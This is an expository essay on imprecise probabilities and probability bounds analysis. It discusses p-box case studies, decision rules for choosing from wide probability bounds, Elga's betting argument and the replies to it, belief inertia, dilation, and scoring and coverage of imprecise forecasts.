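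With precise distributions on the published ranges, the new operation was always worth its cost. With p-boxes on the same ranges, a small part of the output box fell below zero. Iskandar gives neither the size of the possible loss nor an upper limit on its probability. He also doesn't report bounds on the average benefit, which a health service would need to decide by expected value. The two methods give different answers about whether a loss is possible, but his results don't show whether they would lead to different decisions.

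When he made the ranges ten times wider, the lower end of the box dropped to at least −£600,000. He concludes that narrow ranges for poorly known inputs had made the operation look better than the evidence justified. The original ranges may well have been too narrow, but he had no evidence for the factor of ten either. If the £600,000 is a loss per patient, which he doesn't specify, it is hard to believe. Ten years of perfect health are worth £300,000 at his valuation, so a patient would have to lose all of that and also cost an extra £300,000 to treat. He reports no precise analysis with the wider ranges, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the p-boxes from that of the wider ranges.

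The precise result also depends on guessed standard deviations. The original study did not report variances, so Iskandar set each standard deviation at 20% of the mean. This keeps most of the probability well away from the ends of a wide range. Larger standard deviations might have produced some losses in the precise analysis too.

In another example from the same paper, a hypothetical disease model, Iskandar compares p-boxes with uniform distributions for two rates that could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The uniform distributions made long survival look very unlikely, whereas the p-boxes allowed for it. This difference is partly due to the choice of distribution. A uniform distribution from 0 to 10 has a mean of 5, but Iskandar had used means of 0.05 and 1 for the same two rates earlier in the example, so someone who thought those means were about right would not have chosen a uniform distribution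 over that range.

Iskandar assumed in 2021 that all the inputs were independent. He dropped that assumption in his 2026 study of imported animals, which widened the bounds only a little. The median from the precise analysis also barely moved, staying between 1.38 and 1.45 million across the eleven sets of assumptions he tried. Dependence matters much less here than in the six-factor chain partly because only two inputs have p-boxes, and their ranges span factors of 16 and 4, so there are few extreme values to line up. Analysts therefore have to check for each model whether dependence or the individual inputs matter more.

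The most influential input in that study was an assumed median for the infection rate, which nobody had observed. Iskandar took the rate's range, 0.0002 to 0.0032, from an earlier article and added a median of 0.0016 to avoid a vacuous result. This median puts half the probability at or below 0.0016. If all the inputs are independent, using the range alone could as much as double the 47.7% upper limit on the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million. A median is a much weaker assumption than a whole distribution, but a bound that relies on an assumed median depends on more than the evidence.

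The precise analysis used for comparison relied on stronger assumptions. It gave the infection rate a distribution with about 95% of its probability between 0.001 and 0.0022, which nearly excludes both ends of the range. Iskandar reports the median loss from this analysis but not the chance that the loss exceeds 3 million, so we can't compare the two methods on the figure with the widest bounds. The results also don't show whether the bounds settle how many animals to test, because his worked calculation covers testing ten and he doesn't compare that with testing more or fewer.

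In a regulatory case, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the danger to mink and other animals from PCBs, industrial chemicals that had contaminated the Housatonic River in New England. It ran both Monte Carlo simulation and probability bounds analysis on a model of how much contamination a mink takes in. The model's inputs included body weight, food intake and the share of each prey in the diet. Those shares must add up to 100%, so the analysts knew something about the dependence among them before collecting any data.

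The assessment classed the risk as high if the chance of exceeding an upper toxicity threshold was above 20%, low if the chance of exceeding a lower threshold was below 20%, and intermediate otherwise. Under this rule, a wide bound can still determine the class. If the chance of exceeding the upper threshold is between 30% and 90%, the risk is high because the whole range is above 20%. A bound of 10% to 90% would not determine the class. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a single percentage, so its result always falls into one class.

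EPA's slide listing the two methods gives no results for either, so it doesn't show how wide the mink bounds were or how far the simulation differed from them. The final conclusion was high risk for mink and intermediate risk for the short-tailed shrew. That conclusion drew on up to three kinds of evidence for each species, including field surveys, feeding studies and the model, so we can't tell from it whether the bounds alone would have been enough.

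## Choosing an action from a wide bound

Calling a risk "high" or "intermediate" does not tell anyone what to do about it. That also depends on what the precautions cost and how much loss they would prevent. Suppose a disaster at a chemical plant would cost 1,000, in millions of euros. The owner can buy full protection for 50, which removes the risk, or partial protection for 30, which halves it. If p is the probability of a disaster without protection, the expected losses are

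no protection: 1,000p

partial protection: 30 + 500p

full protection: 50

No protection and full protection are equally good when 1,000p = 50, so the action threshold between them is p = 0.05. In general, the threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose the evidence shows only that p is between one in a million and 0.1.

| Option | Expected loss if p is one in a million | Expected loss if p is 0.1 |
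|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.001 | 100 |
| Partial protection | 30 | 80 |
| Full protection | 50 | 50 |

The threshold lies inside the bound, so the owner must either use a further rule to choose an action or accept that the evidence does not determine the choice.

### Rules that always give an answer

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the main rules for choosing with a credal set. The worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, ranks options only by their highest expected losses, which are 100, 80 and 50, so the owner buys full protection. The best-case rule, Γ-maximax, ranks them only by their lowest expected losses, so the owner buys nothing.

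Hurwicz's rule mixes the two. With a weight of w on the worst case, the score of an option is

w × highest expected loss + (1 − w) × lowest expected loss

No protection scores about 100w and full protection scores 50, so the owner buys full protection if w is above one half and nothing if w is below it. Partial protection never has the lowest score. In this example the rule is equivalent to using a single probability of about 0.1w, because no option gets better as p rises. An owner with a weight of 0.3 acts like someone who believes that p is 0.03, although the 0.3 reflects the owner's attitude to risk and has nothing to do with the plant.

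Bradley's *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* also describes minimax regret, which selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what you lose and what you would have lost with the best option for the true state of affairs. Using expected losses, the greatest regret is 50 for no protection (if p is 0.1), just under 50 for full protection (if p is one in a million), and 30 for partial protection, so this rule selects partial protection. Each of the three options is therefore the only choice under some rule, given the same evidence and costs.

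### Rules that only eliminate options

Other rules remove the options the evidence counts against and keep the rest. Interval dominance removes an option if its lowest expected loss is above another option's highest. The smallest of the three highest expected losses is 50, and no option's lowest expected loss is above 50, so the rule keeps all three.

This rule can keep options that nobody should choose. Suppose a second contractor offers the same partial protection for 45 instead of 30. Its expected loss runs from 45 to 95, which overlaps the cheaper offer's range of 30 to 80, so interval dominance does not remove it, even though it costs 15 more whatever p is. Comparing the two ranges lets p take different values for the two offers, the same mistake that made (a + b)^a too wide. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gives a similar example. Troffaes avoids such cases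 by first removing any option that another one beats in every outcome. He recommends interval dominance mainly as a quick filter, because it needs only two optimisations per option. For 20 options, that is 40 optimisations, compared with 380 for comparing every pair in both directions.

Maximality uses those pairwise comparisons, with the same p for both options, and removes an option only if some other option is better for every p in the bound. Partial protection is better than full protection when p is below 0.04 and better than no protection when p is above 0.06, so neither removes it. No protection is better than full protection only when p is below 0.05, so neither of those removes the other, and all three options are maximal.

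E-admissibility is stricter, because an option survives only if it is at least as good as every alternative at some single p in the bound. No protection is best up to 0.05 and full protection is best from 0.05 upwards, so partial protection is never best. Partial protection is better than none only when p is above 0.06, and full protection is better still at those values.

| Rule | Options left |
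|---|---|
| Worst case | Full |
| Best case | None |
| Hurwicz, weight on worst case above one half | Full |
| Hurwicz, weight on worst case below one half | None |
| Minimax regret | Partial |
| Interval dominance | None, partial, full |
| Maximality | None, partial, full |
| E-admissibility | None, full |

The difference between maximality and E-admissibility comes down to whether the owner can mix options. Suppose the owner tosses a coin and buys full protection on heads and nothing on tails. The expected loss is then

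0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1,000p = 25 + 500p

The coin halves the risk, as partial protection does, but costs 25 instead of 30. Few owners would decide a plant's safety by tossing a coin, but an owner with two identical plants doesn't need to. Fully protecting one plant and leaving the other unprotected costs 50, while partially protecting both costs 60 and leaves the same expected damage. Troffaes shows that the two rules always agree when mixtures are available or when there are only two options. If partial protection cost less than 25, it would also be E-admissible, because it would be the best option for values of p around 0.05.

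If the owner has only one plant and won't randomise, the case for dropping partial protection is weaker but still good, because no probability in the bound justifies buying it. The owner might still defend the purchase as a way to limit regret, which E-admissibility doesn't consider.

### What a precise mean would recommend

A Bayesian needs only the mean of p here, because this is a single event. If the analyst gives p a log-uniform distribution over the bound, the mean is

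(0.1 − 0.000001) / ln 100,000 = 0.0087

The expected loss without protection is €8.7 million, so the owner should buy nothing, and the choice isn't close. With a uniform distribution, the mean is 0.0500005, which makes full protection better by €500 in a decision about €50 million. Someone who chose the uniform distribution for lack of a better idea would in effect be basing the decision on the sixth decimal place of the lower limit.

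Unlike the analyst with the bound, the analyst who uses a log-uniform distribution has a clear recommendation. This is an advantage only if that analyst has reason to think that small values of p are so much more likely than large ones, and did not choose the distribution merely because it is customary for quantities that span orders of magnitude.

### Wide bounds that settle a choice and narrow ones that don't

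Suppose further study lowers the upper limit from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound still spans four orders of magnitude, but the expected loss without protection is now at most 10, while the other options cost at least 30. Every rule in the table therefore selects no protection. The owner doesn't need a more precise estimate, since no value in the range would change the decision.

As in the earlier accident example, a narrow bound of 0.04 to 0.06 would leave open the choice between full protection and none. But the wrong choice would raise the expected loss by at most 10, whereas under the original bound it could raise it by as much as 50. An owner who can't decide could therefore pick either without much worry.

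The same bound can settle one decision and leave another open. If a disaster would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for full protection falls to 0.005, which is inside the range from one in a million to 0.01.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that decision rules which allow more than one action permit irrational behaviour. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he admits that when there is little evidence, a range such as 10% to 80% can seem more natural than an exact figure.

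But suppose someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other:

Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.

Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and your opinion of H will not change between them. If you accept both, you win $5 whatever happens. You don't have to accept both, since someone nearly sure of H would do better with B alone. But refusing both gives up a guaranteed $5, and Elga takes it as obvious that no perfectly rational person would do this.

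Anyone with a precise probability avoids the mistake. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and B if it is above 40%, so at least one of them is worth taking whatever the probability. But with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional when it is considered on its own, so you may refuse A and then refuse B.

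A defender of ranges could adopt a stricter rule, such as betting at the midpoint. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. At a midpoint of 45%, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Evidence too thin to support a probability of exactly 45% also seems too thin to require a price of exactly $45. Hurwicz's rule has the same problem, because an exact weight also produces exact prices.

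In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows the midpoint rule may not even behave like a person with precise probabilities. In Walley's football example, the ranges for a win, a draw and a loss have midpoints of 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. Suppose someone sells a ticket on each result at those prices, and each ticket pays one euro if its result happens. The seller collects about 96 cents and has to pay out a euro.

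Elga also considers three ways of tying the second choice to the first. One is to narrow the range after each choice, so that refusing A leaves you with a range of 60% to 80% for H and you then accept B. But you learn nothing new about H by refusing A, so your confidence in H shouldn't change, just as putting on a raincoat shouldn't make you more confident of rain.

Another proposal is to plan, when you refuse bet A, to accept bet B, and then to keep to that plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered B on two occasions, once just after refusing A and once without ever having been offered A. Her possible gains and losses from B are the same both times, so he argues that she can't be rationally required to accept it on one occasion and free to refuse it on the other. He gives the same answer to the third proposal, on which it is rational to refuse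 either bet but irrational to refuse both.

He is right that nothing about B has changed. Once Sally has refused A, the certain $5 is gone and B is an ordinary gamble. If she made a mistake, it was refusing A without considering what she would do next.

### Replies to Elga

Chandler uses this point to show that someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will never refuse both bets. Suppose the range is 10% to 80%. If you have accepted A, accepting B as well guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves an expected result that could be as low as −$5, so you will accept B. If you have refused A, B on its own could have an expected result of −$7.50, so you will refuse B too and end up with nothing. At the start, you can foresee that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so you accept A and then B.

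The proof requires you to be certain that you will choose rationally at the second step, remember the first choice, and know your own range. Chandler points out that Elga gives no reason to insist on his principle when these conditions don't hold. Elga has since conceded that his argument does not rule out the worst-case rule.

Even if you think ahead, the more permissive rules still allow you to refuse both bets. Suppose you follow E-admissibility and have no idea what you will do about B, so you give yourself a 50% chance of accepting it whatever you do about A. If the probability of H is 80%, refusing A has an expected gain of $5 and accepting it has an expected gain of zero, so the rule allows you to refuse A. When you are then offered B, refusing it is the better choice if the probability of H is 10%, so the rule allows you to refuse B too. Chandler reaches the same conclusion, although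 the figures he prints for the first step favour accepting A.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule may pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose a bet wins $15 or loses $10 on an event whose probability is exactly 50%. Its expected gain is $2.50, so you would take it. Suppose you can first read a free report which, whatever it contains, will leave you with a range of 0 to 100% for the event's probability. After reading it, you would refuse the bet because its worst case is now a loss of $10. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to read the report. Elga attributes the discovery of such cases to the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

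In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend the permissive rules instead. They argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a person should make the best decision available at the time but need not avoid every sequence of choices that looks bad afterwards. This is a good answer if B comes as a surprise, but it is less convincing in Elga's case, because you know about both bets from the beginning and can see that you are about to give up $5.

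They also compare the problem with choices between goods that nobody can rank. Someone who can't say whether a safer design is better than a cheaper one could end up, after two separate choices, with a design that is both less safe and more expensive than one they turned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their argument that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that unrankable goods don't exist, which seems too much to conclude from a pair of bets.

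The problem does not arise if you decide on both bets together. The options are then to accept both, accept only A, accept only B or accept neither. Accepting neither is worse than accepting both whatever happens, so every rule discussed here rejects it. Chandler notes that Elga's bettor never faces this choice, because the bets are offered one at a time. But organisations can often consider related decisions together. Elga's argument gives them a strong reason to do so if they use ranges, but it does not show that they should replace the ranges with single numbers.

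Elga's conclusion also wouldn't settle what the plant's owner should do. He says explicitly that two precise probabilities may both be rational on the same evidence. One analyst could put p at 0.0087 and another at 0.06, and they would give opposite advice. Each analyst's advice would be definite, but the owner would still have to choose which one to believe.

### When the evidence leaves the choice open

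The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason to use ranges is to represent options we can't compare. Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. If the owner were indifferent between full protection and none, cutting the price of full protection from 50 to 49 would make the owner prefer it. With the original bound, the cut only moves the threshold from 0.05 to 0.049, which is still well inside the range.

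Bradley separates what rationality demands from how someone should act. He argues that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only rule out bad options. A choice among the rest is "arational", meaning that reason neither requires nor forbids it. He also warns that ruling out the bad options may show only that the best option is among those left, not that those left are equally good.

That is a reasonable account of what the evidence can do, but the owner still has to choose, because doing nothing leaves the plant with no protection, which is one of the three options. An analyst who reports only "undecided" favours that option in practice. The analyst could more usefully report that full protection is worth buying if the owner thinks p is above 0.05, and that the evidence allows values both above and below 0.05.

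The decision then passes to whoever has the authority to say how much caution is appropriate. If only the company would bear the loss, that is the owner. If the disaster would mostly harm the neighbours, a regulator has a better claim to decide, because the owner has an interest in the cheaper option. Either way, the analyst shouldn't make the choice without saying so, by picking a decision rule and reporting only its result.

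A Bayesian will say that the question about p has not gone away. Whoever buys full protection acts as if p were at least 0.05, so they might as well discuss whether it is. They often should, and the discussion may not require a full distribution. Suppose the analyst is at least 56% confident that p is below 0.01. Even if all the remaining confidence goes to the worst value, 0.1, the mean is at most

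0.56 × 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.0496

This is just below the threshold, so going without protection has the lowest expected loss. If the analyst had that much confidence but left it out because no study supported it, "undecided" was a failure of the analysis. If further questions produce no stable answer, "undecided" is a finding about the evidence. In that case the owner may want to pay for research, although even perfect knowledge of p couldn't lower the expected loss by more than 50.

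Leaving such choices to discretion also creates a version of Elga's problem. Suppose a company owns two identical plants with the same unknown p. It refuses to pay 40 for full protection at the first plant, then pays 50 for it at the second. Each decision is permissible, because thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05 both lie inside the bound. But buying at the first plant and refusing at the second would have left the same risk and cost 10 less. A company that knows both offers are coming can avoid this by considering them together, or by setting in advance a maximum price for protection at any plant with this bound.

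### Letting the most extreme distribution decide

Critics of the worst-case rule complain that the most pessimistic distribution in the credal set determines the choice, however implausible it is. This is correct in the plant example, where the owner buys full protection whenever the upper limit is above 0.05, regardless of the rest of the range.

Suppose the owner consults 100 experts, of whom 99 say that p is 0.001 and one says that it is 0.1. If the credal set includes all their opinions, the worst-case rule requires spending 50 on full protection. The average of their estimates is about 0.002, which gives an expected loss of only 2 without protection. If the analyst leaves out the dissenter, the worst-case rule also selects no protection. Because the decision depends on one opinion, anyone who wants protection has a reason to find an expert with a high estimate. Under the best-case rule,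 anyone who wants to avoid the expense would have a reason to find one with a low estimate.

Bradley gives a case in which the worst-case rule looks too timid. You can have £2 for certain, or a ticket that pays £100 if some proposition is true and £1 if it is false, and you know nothing about the proposition. Under this rule you take the £2, giving up a possible £100 to secure one extra pound. The ticket has the higher expected value if the proposition is more than about 1% likely, but Bradley points out that someone who knows nothing can't assume even that. People who find the rule absurd here may be assuming that the proposition isn't that improbable. If so, their credal set should exclude the tiny probabilities, and under the rule they would then take the ticket.

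The worst-case rule judges each option under the distribution that is worst for that option, as if an opponent chose the distribution after seeing the decision. The usual description of the rule as acting on the most extreme distribution is therefore also not quite accurate. Troffaes discusses bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The rule selects the third, since the other two have expected payoffs that could be as low as 1.2 and 2.28. Yet no single chance of heads makes the third bet the best choice. Choosing the first bet with 20% probability and the second with 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so for any chance of heads, at least one of those two bets has a higher expected payoff than the third.

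Choosing the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss is sensible against a real opponent, or for an owner who has promised to keep the expected loss below a fixed limit. Troffaes says this rule is appropriate for people who are interested only in the most pessimistic solution. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss has less reason to use it, because a chemical plant does not become more dangerous as a result of the owner's choosing a particular action.

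Averages also depend on extreme values, though less completely. In the log-uniform analysis, values of p above 0.01 have 20% of the probability but contribute 90% of the mean. If the upper limit were 1 instead of 0.1, the mean would rise from 0.0087 to 0.072, and the Bayesian would recommend full protection as well. A Bayesian can give the highest values less weight but has to decide how much less, and that choice can determine the recommendation.

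The worst-case rule is not reliably cautious, because its result depends on which dangers the analyst has included. Suppose full protection involves a new chemical that could cause a disaster costing 1,000, with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.06. The highest expected loss with full protection is then 110, more than the 100 for no protection and the 80 for partial protection. The rule now selects partial protection, but it would have selected full protection if the analyst had bounded only the original danger.

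## Whether bounds shrink with evidence and whether their honesty can be tested

A wide bound is easier to accept as an honest report if more evidence would narrow it. But some credal sets never narrow, however much data the analyst collects, and others widen when the analyst learns something true.

### A bound that no data can move

Recall the valve manager, who has a good supplier with a 1% failure rate and a bad one with a 19% rate. Write q for the probability that the valves came from the bad one. If one valve fails, Bayes's rule changes q to

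0.19q / (0.19q + 0.01(1 − q))

After the failure, a manager who started at 50% moves to 95%, and one who started at 5% moves to 50%. But a manager who started at 0 or 1 doesn't move, so if the credal set contains every q from 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1.

More failures don't narrow the range. After ten in a row, almost anyone would blame the bad supplier, but someone who started at about one in six trillion would only have reached 50%, and the set also contains people who started even lower. Excluding priors of exactly 0 and 1 therefore doesn't help. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it for any two competing hypotheses. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who admits every prior about a coin, sees it land heads 100 times in a row, and still puts the probability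 of heads anywhere between 0 and 1.

The facts that narrowed the bound on the spill did so by removing distributions from the set. Learning the median, for example, removed every distribution with a different median. Bayes's rule instead revises each member of a credal set, and removes a member only if it gave the data a probability of zero.

Walley knew about inertia and was not troubled by it. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state, unlikely to be much use in practice, and pointed out that a nearly vacuous set can still narrow with evidence. If the manager's range for q is 1% to 99%, one failure changes it to 16% to 99.9%, and three failures raise the lower limit to 98.6%. But the manager then needs a reason for excluding values below 1%. A manager with no evidence about the supplier has to choose between a range that assumes nothing and one that can narrow as evidence arrives.

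Peden and colleagues point out that a credal set, even one whose range looks moderate, is inert when the priors at its limits are dogmatic, meaning that evidence never narrows the range. Suppose one prior in the set assigns probability 1 to a coin's chance of heads being exactly 0.1, and another assigns probability 1 to its being exactly 0.9. No sequence of tosses will change either prior, so the range never becomes narrower than 0.1 to 0.9.

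### Walley's remedy

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia by admitting only priors that data can move. Each prior acts like a record of s imaginary earlier trials, a fraction t of which produced the event. The analyst fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. If the event then happens n times in N real trials, the probability that it happens on the next one is

(n + st) / (N + s)

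Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the bound

[n / (N + s), (n + s) / (N + s)]

The lower limit is calculated as if none of the imaginary trials produced the event, and the upper limit as if all of them did. With s = 2 imaginary trials and no events in 100 real trials, the bound is 0 to 2/102, or about 2%. Its width is s / (N + s), where N is the number of real trials, so it always shrinks as trials accumulate, whatever their results. With no real trials the bound is 0 to 1, but it does not stay there, because a modest number of observations outweighs every prior in the set.

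Analysts must assume a value for s, commonly 1 or 2, and that value determines how fast the bound shrinks. After a run of trials without an event, the lower limit is always 0, and the table shows the upper limit.

| Trials without an event | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.1% |

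After ten trials, the midpoints of the bounds for s = 1 and s = 2 equal the estimates from the Jeffreys and uniform priors, respectively, for the component that survived ten tests. The model therefore replaces a choice between priors with a choice of s. This is an improvement because one value of s covers a whole family of priors, but the choice can still settle a decision. After 30 trials without an accident, the upper limit is 3.2% with s = 1 and 6.3% with s = 2, so only the second exceeds an action threshold of 5%.

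The priors also carry a less visible assumption. Peden and colleagues note that someone who uses priors of this kind is certain, before the first toss, that a coin tossed for ever will land heads at least once. Likewise, an analyst who applies the model to a component is certain that it will eventually fail if the tests never stop. This assumption is harmless for most components, but it doesn't come from the test results.

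A bound of 0 to 2% is also easy to misread. It is a range for the probability of an event on the next trial, averaged over the analyst's uncertainty about the underlying chance, so the underlying chance itself could be above 2%. A component with a 2% chance of failure would survive 100 tests about 13% of the time, and the usual 95% upper confidence limit after 100 tests without a failure is about 3%. The width of Walley's bound measures how much the choice of prior matters and doesn't include sampling error.

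The model needs a lot of data to show that an event is rare. With s = 2, the upper limit on the event's probability falls below one in a million only after about two million trials without the event, and the trials must all be alike. If there have been no trials, the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

### A fair coin whose probability widens

The philosopher Roger White devised a case in which a precise probability becomes vacuous. A friend chooses a statement X that you know nothing about, such as that some obscure river is longer than 300 km. Your friend paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, X or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with X showing. How likely is it that it landed heads?

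Before the toss, the answer was exactly 1/2. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if it is false. If x is your probability for X, then

P(heads, given that X shows) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

You know nothing about X, so x could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could your probability for heads. If "not X" had shown, that probability would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. This widening is called dilation.

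White thinks it shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. Seeing an unfamiliar statement on a coin doesn't seem to tell you anything about how the coin landed. Worse, you knew in advance that your range would be 0 to 1 whichever side showed. Under Bas van Fraassen's principle that your present opinion should match the one you expect to have later, you should have that range before looking, which would be absurd for a fair coin.

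Defenders reply that the statement is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. Seeing an X tells someone who is sure the river is longer than 300 km that the coin landed heads, and tells someone who is sure it is shorter that the coin landed tails. People with different values of x would all start at 1/2 for heads and then disagree after seeing the X, though none of them had made a mistake. A credal set behaves like that group. Your friend, who knows the river, can tell how the coin landed, so anyone who keeps offering your friend even odds will lose money.

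The two vacuous ranges also represent different opinions. After an X, heads and X are either both true or both false, whereas after a "not X", exactly one of them is true. The interval for heads does not show this difference, just as separate intervals for a win, a draw and a loss did not show the football fan's view that a win was more likely than a draw.

Dilation explains the earlier case of the free report that someone following the worst-case rule would pay not to read. If the bet in that case wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, its expected value is 25x − 10 once X shows and 25(1 − x) − 10 once "not X" shows. The worst case is −$10 either way, at x = 0 after X and x = 1 after "not X", so you would refuse both times. But each side shows half the time, so the two expected values average $2.50 whatever x is. By refusing both times you give x two different values, much as careless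 interval arithmetic did with one variable.

An engineering version makes the widening seem less strange. Suppose a pump has a 25% chance of being broken, and a warning light is on. You don't know whether the installer wired the light to come on when the pump is broken or when it is working. Given the light, the probability that the pump is broken is either 100% or 0%, depending on the wiring. Most people would ignore the light and stay at 25%, as would a Bayesian who thinks the two wirings are equally likely. Dilation correctly describes what the light could mean, but it does damage when a decision rule makes you pay not to look at the light.

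Width is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence someone has. The probability was exactly 1/2 at first because a fair coin is symmetrical, and an observation that added to the evidence widened it to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

### Why no score rewards an honest range

De Finetti's squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, one under which nobody expects to do better by misreporting a belief. If you believe that the probability of rain is p and report r, your expected penalty is

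p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Your report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is zero only if r = p, so reporting your actual belief is the unique best choice, which makes the rule strictly proper.

De Finetti had a reason to prefer this to betting. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) describe a bookmaker who must quote one price for a bet against someone who already knows the answer. Any price between 0 and 1 loses for certain, so the bookmaker does best to quote 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to his or her real opinion. A bookmaker who may quote separate buying and selling prices can safely offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1. Those are the vacuous bounds, and because the bookmaker quotes them to guard against the customer's knowledge, they reveal nothing about his or her opinion.

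Scoring a range is harder than scoring a single probability. Suppose a forecaster reports a lower probability a and an upper probability b, and receives a penalty of (1 − b)² if the event happens and a² if it does not. Reporting 0 to 1 would then always give a penalty of zero, so the rule also needs a penalty for width, say (b − a)/4. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair then minimizes the expected total penalty by reporting 0.25 to 0.75, which gives 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for reporting exactly 1/2. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and minimizes the worst-case total penalty also reports 0.25 to 0.75. Doubling the width penalty makes both report exactly 1/2. Under either version, the two forecasters give the same report, so their reports do not show which of them knows that the coin is fair.

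Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that the trouble is general: no continuous rule that scores lower and upper probabilities with a single real number is strictly proper. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) shows where the conflict lies for rules under which an honest report must score at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. If that set contains every probability, the honest report is the vacuous one, so it must score at least as well as any other whatever the probability of the event. A forecaster with one precise probability then has nothing to gain from reporting it instead of the vacuous report. Carried through, the argument shows that the rule must give every forecast the same score.

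This is awkward for anyone who thinks beliefs are rational because they are accurate. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly generalised version of the 2012 theorem to argue that Joyce can't both hold this view and say that beliefs should be imprecise. Their argument is less of a problem for Walley, who never based his case on accuracy scores.

Two approaches partly avoid the theorem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane gave a two-part score whose second part matters only when the first is tied. Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary squared penalty and ask which single forecasts the person would find acceptable. Under E-admissibility, each probability in the credal set has exactly one best forecast, which is itself, so the acceptable forecasts reproduce the whole set. Maximality also accepts forecasts in any gaps, so a set containing only 0.2 and 0.6 yields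 every forecast from 0.2 to 0.6. The worst-case rule gives a single forecast, which is 0.5 if the range includes it and otherwise the end nearer 0.5, so a range of 0.2 to 0.6 yields 0.5 and one of 0.1 to 0.3 yields 0.3. Even under E-admissibility, a forecaster submits only one number for scoring, and the penalty gives no reason to list all the other acceptable forecasts.

### Checking ranges against what happened

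The more familiar test is coverage, the proportion of cases in which a range contains the true value. For the spills, anyone can check coverage once the measurements are available.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An analyst who reports that every fraction lies between 0 and 1 is always right. One who does this for nineteen spills and then reports 0.5 to 0.5001 for the twentieth achieves at least 95% coverage without saying anything useful about any of them. A test therefore has to include width as well as coverage. The right trade-off between the two depends on what the ranges are for, so no formula can set it without that information.

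A range for a *probability* is harder to check, because nobody observes the probability of a single event. If an analyst gives "10% to 30%" for each of 200 unrelated events, we can see whether roughly 20 to 60 of them happen. Even if they do, any particular range could still be wrong. We can't do this check at all when an analyst has bounded the probability of only one catastrophe.

Bounds from a credal set can also have poor coverage. If an event's true chance is 3%, the bounds from Walley's model with s = 2 and 100 trials contain 3% only when the event happens two or three times, which it does about 45% of the time. This doesn't refute the model, which was never meant to produce confidence intervals, but readers who expect "bounds" to contain the truth would be wrong more often than right in this case.

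Martin (2021), in *Inferential models and the decision-theoretic implications of the validity property*, starts from coverage instead. He requires a method to be valid, meaning that it passes Balch and colleagues' test, which limits how often a false statement can receive strong belief. He shows that a valid method's credal set consists of every distribution that assigns each of the method's confidence regions a probability at least as high as the region's stated confidence level.

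The worry is that a method this careful would be too cautious to use. Martin examines it by comparing the decisions. Suppose the scale with an error of 1 kg reads 10.3 kg, and you must state the parcel's weight, with a penalty equal to the square of your error. If you state a, the expected penalty under an ordinary flat-prior distribution is

(a − 10.3)² + 1

Martin's upper expected penalty, the largest in the credal set, is

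(a − 10.3)² + 1.6 |a − 10.3| + 1

The second is higher for every answer except 10.3, where they are equal, and 10.3 is the best answer under both. In another example, with seven successes in 18 trials, the two methods give almost the same estimate of the chance of success. He also proves that a valid method is seldom much too optimistic about any action. There is at most a 10% chance that, for some action, the upper expected loss is less than a tenth of the worst loss the action could bring among all the values at least as plausible as the true one. For any other fraction, the chance is likewise at most that fraction.

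In a numerical experiment with 50 trials and a true chance of 0.3, the valid method satisfied a stronger version of this guarantee and the ordinary distribution did not. Martin leaves open whether this difference has practical consequences, and it is hard to see what they would be if both methods choose the same action.

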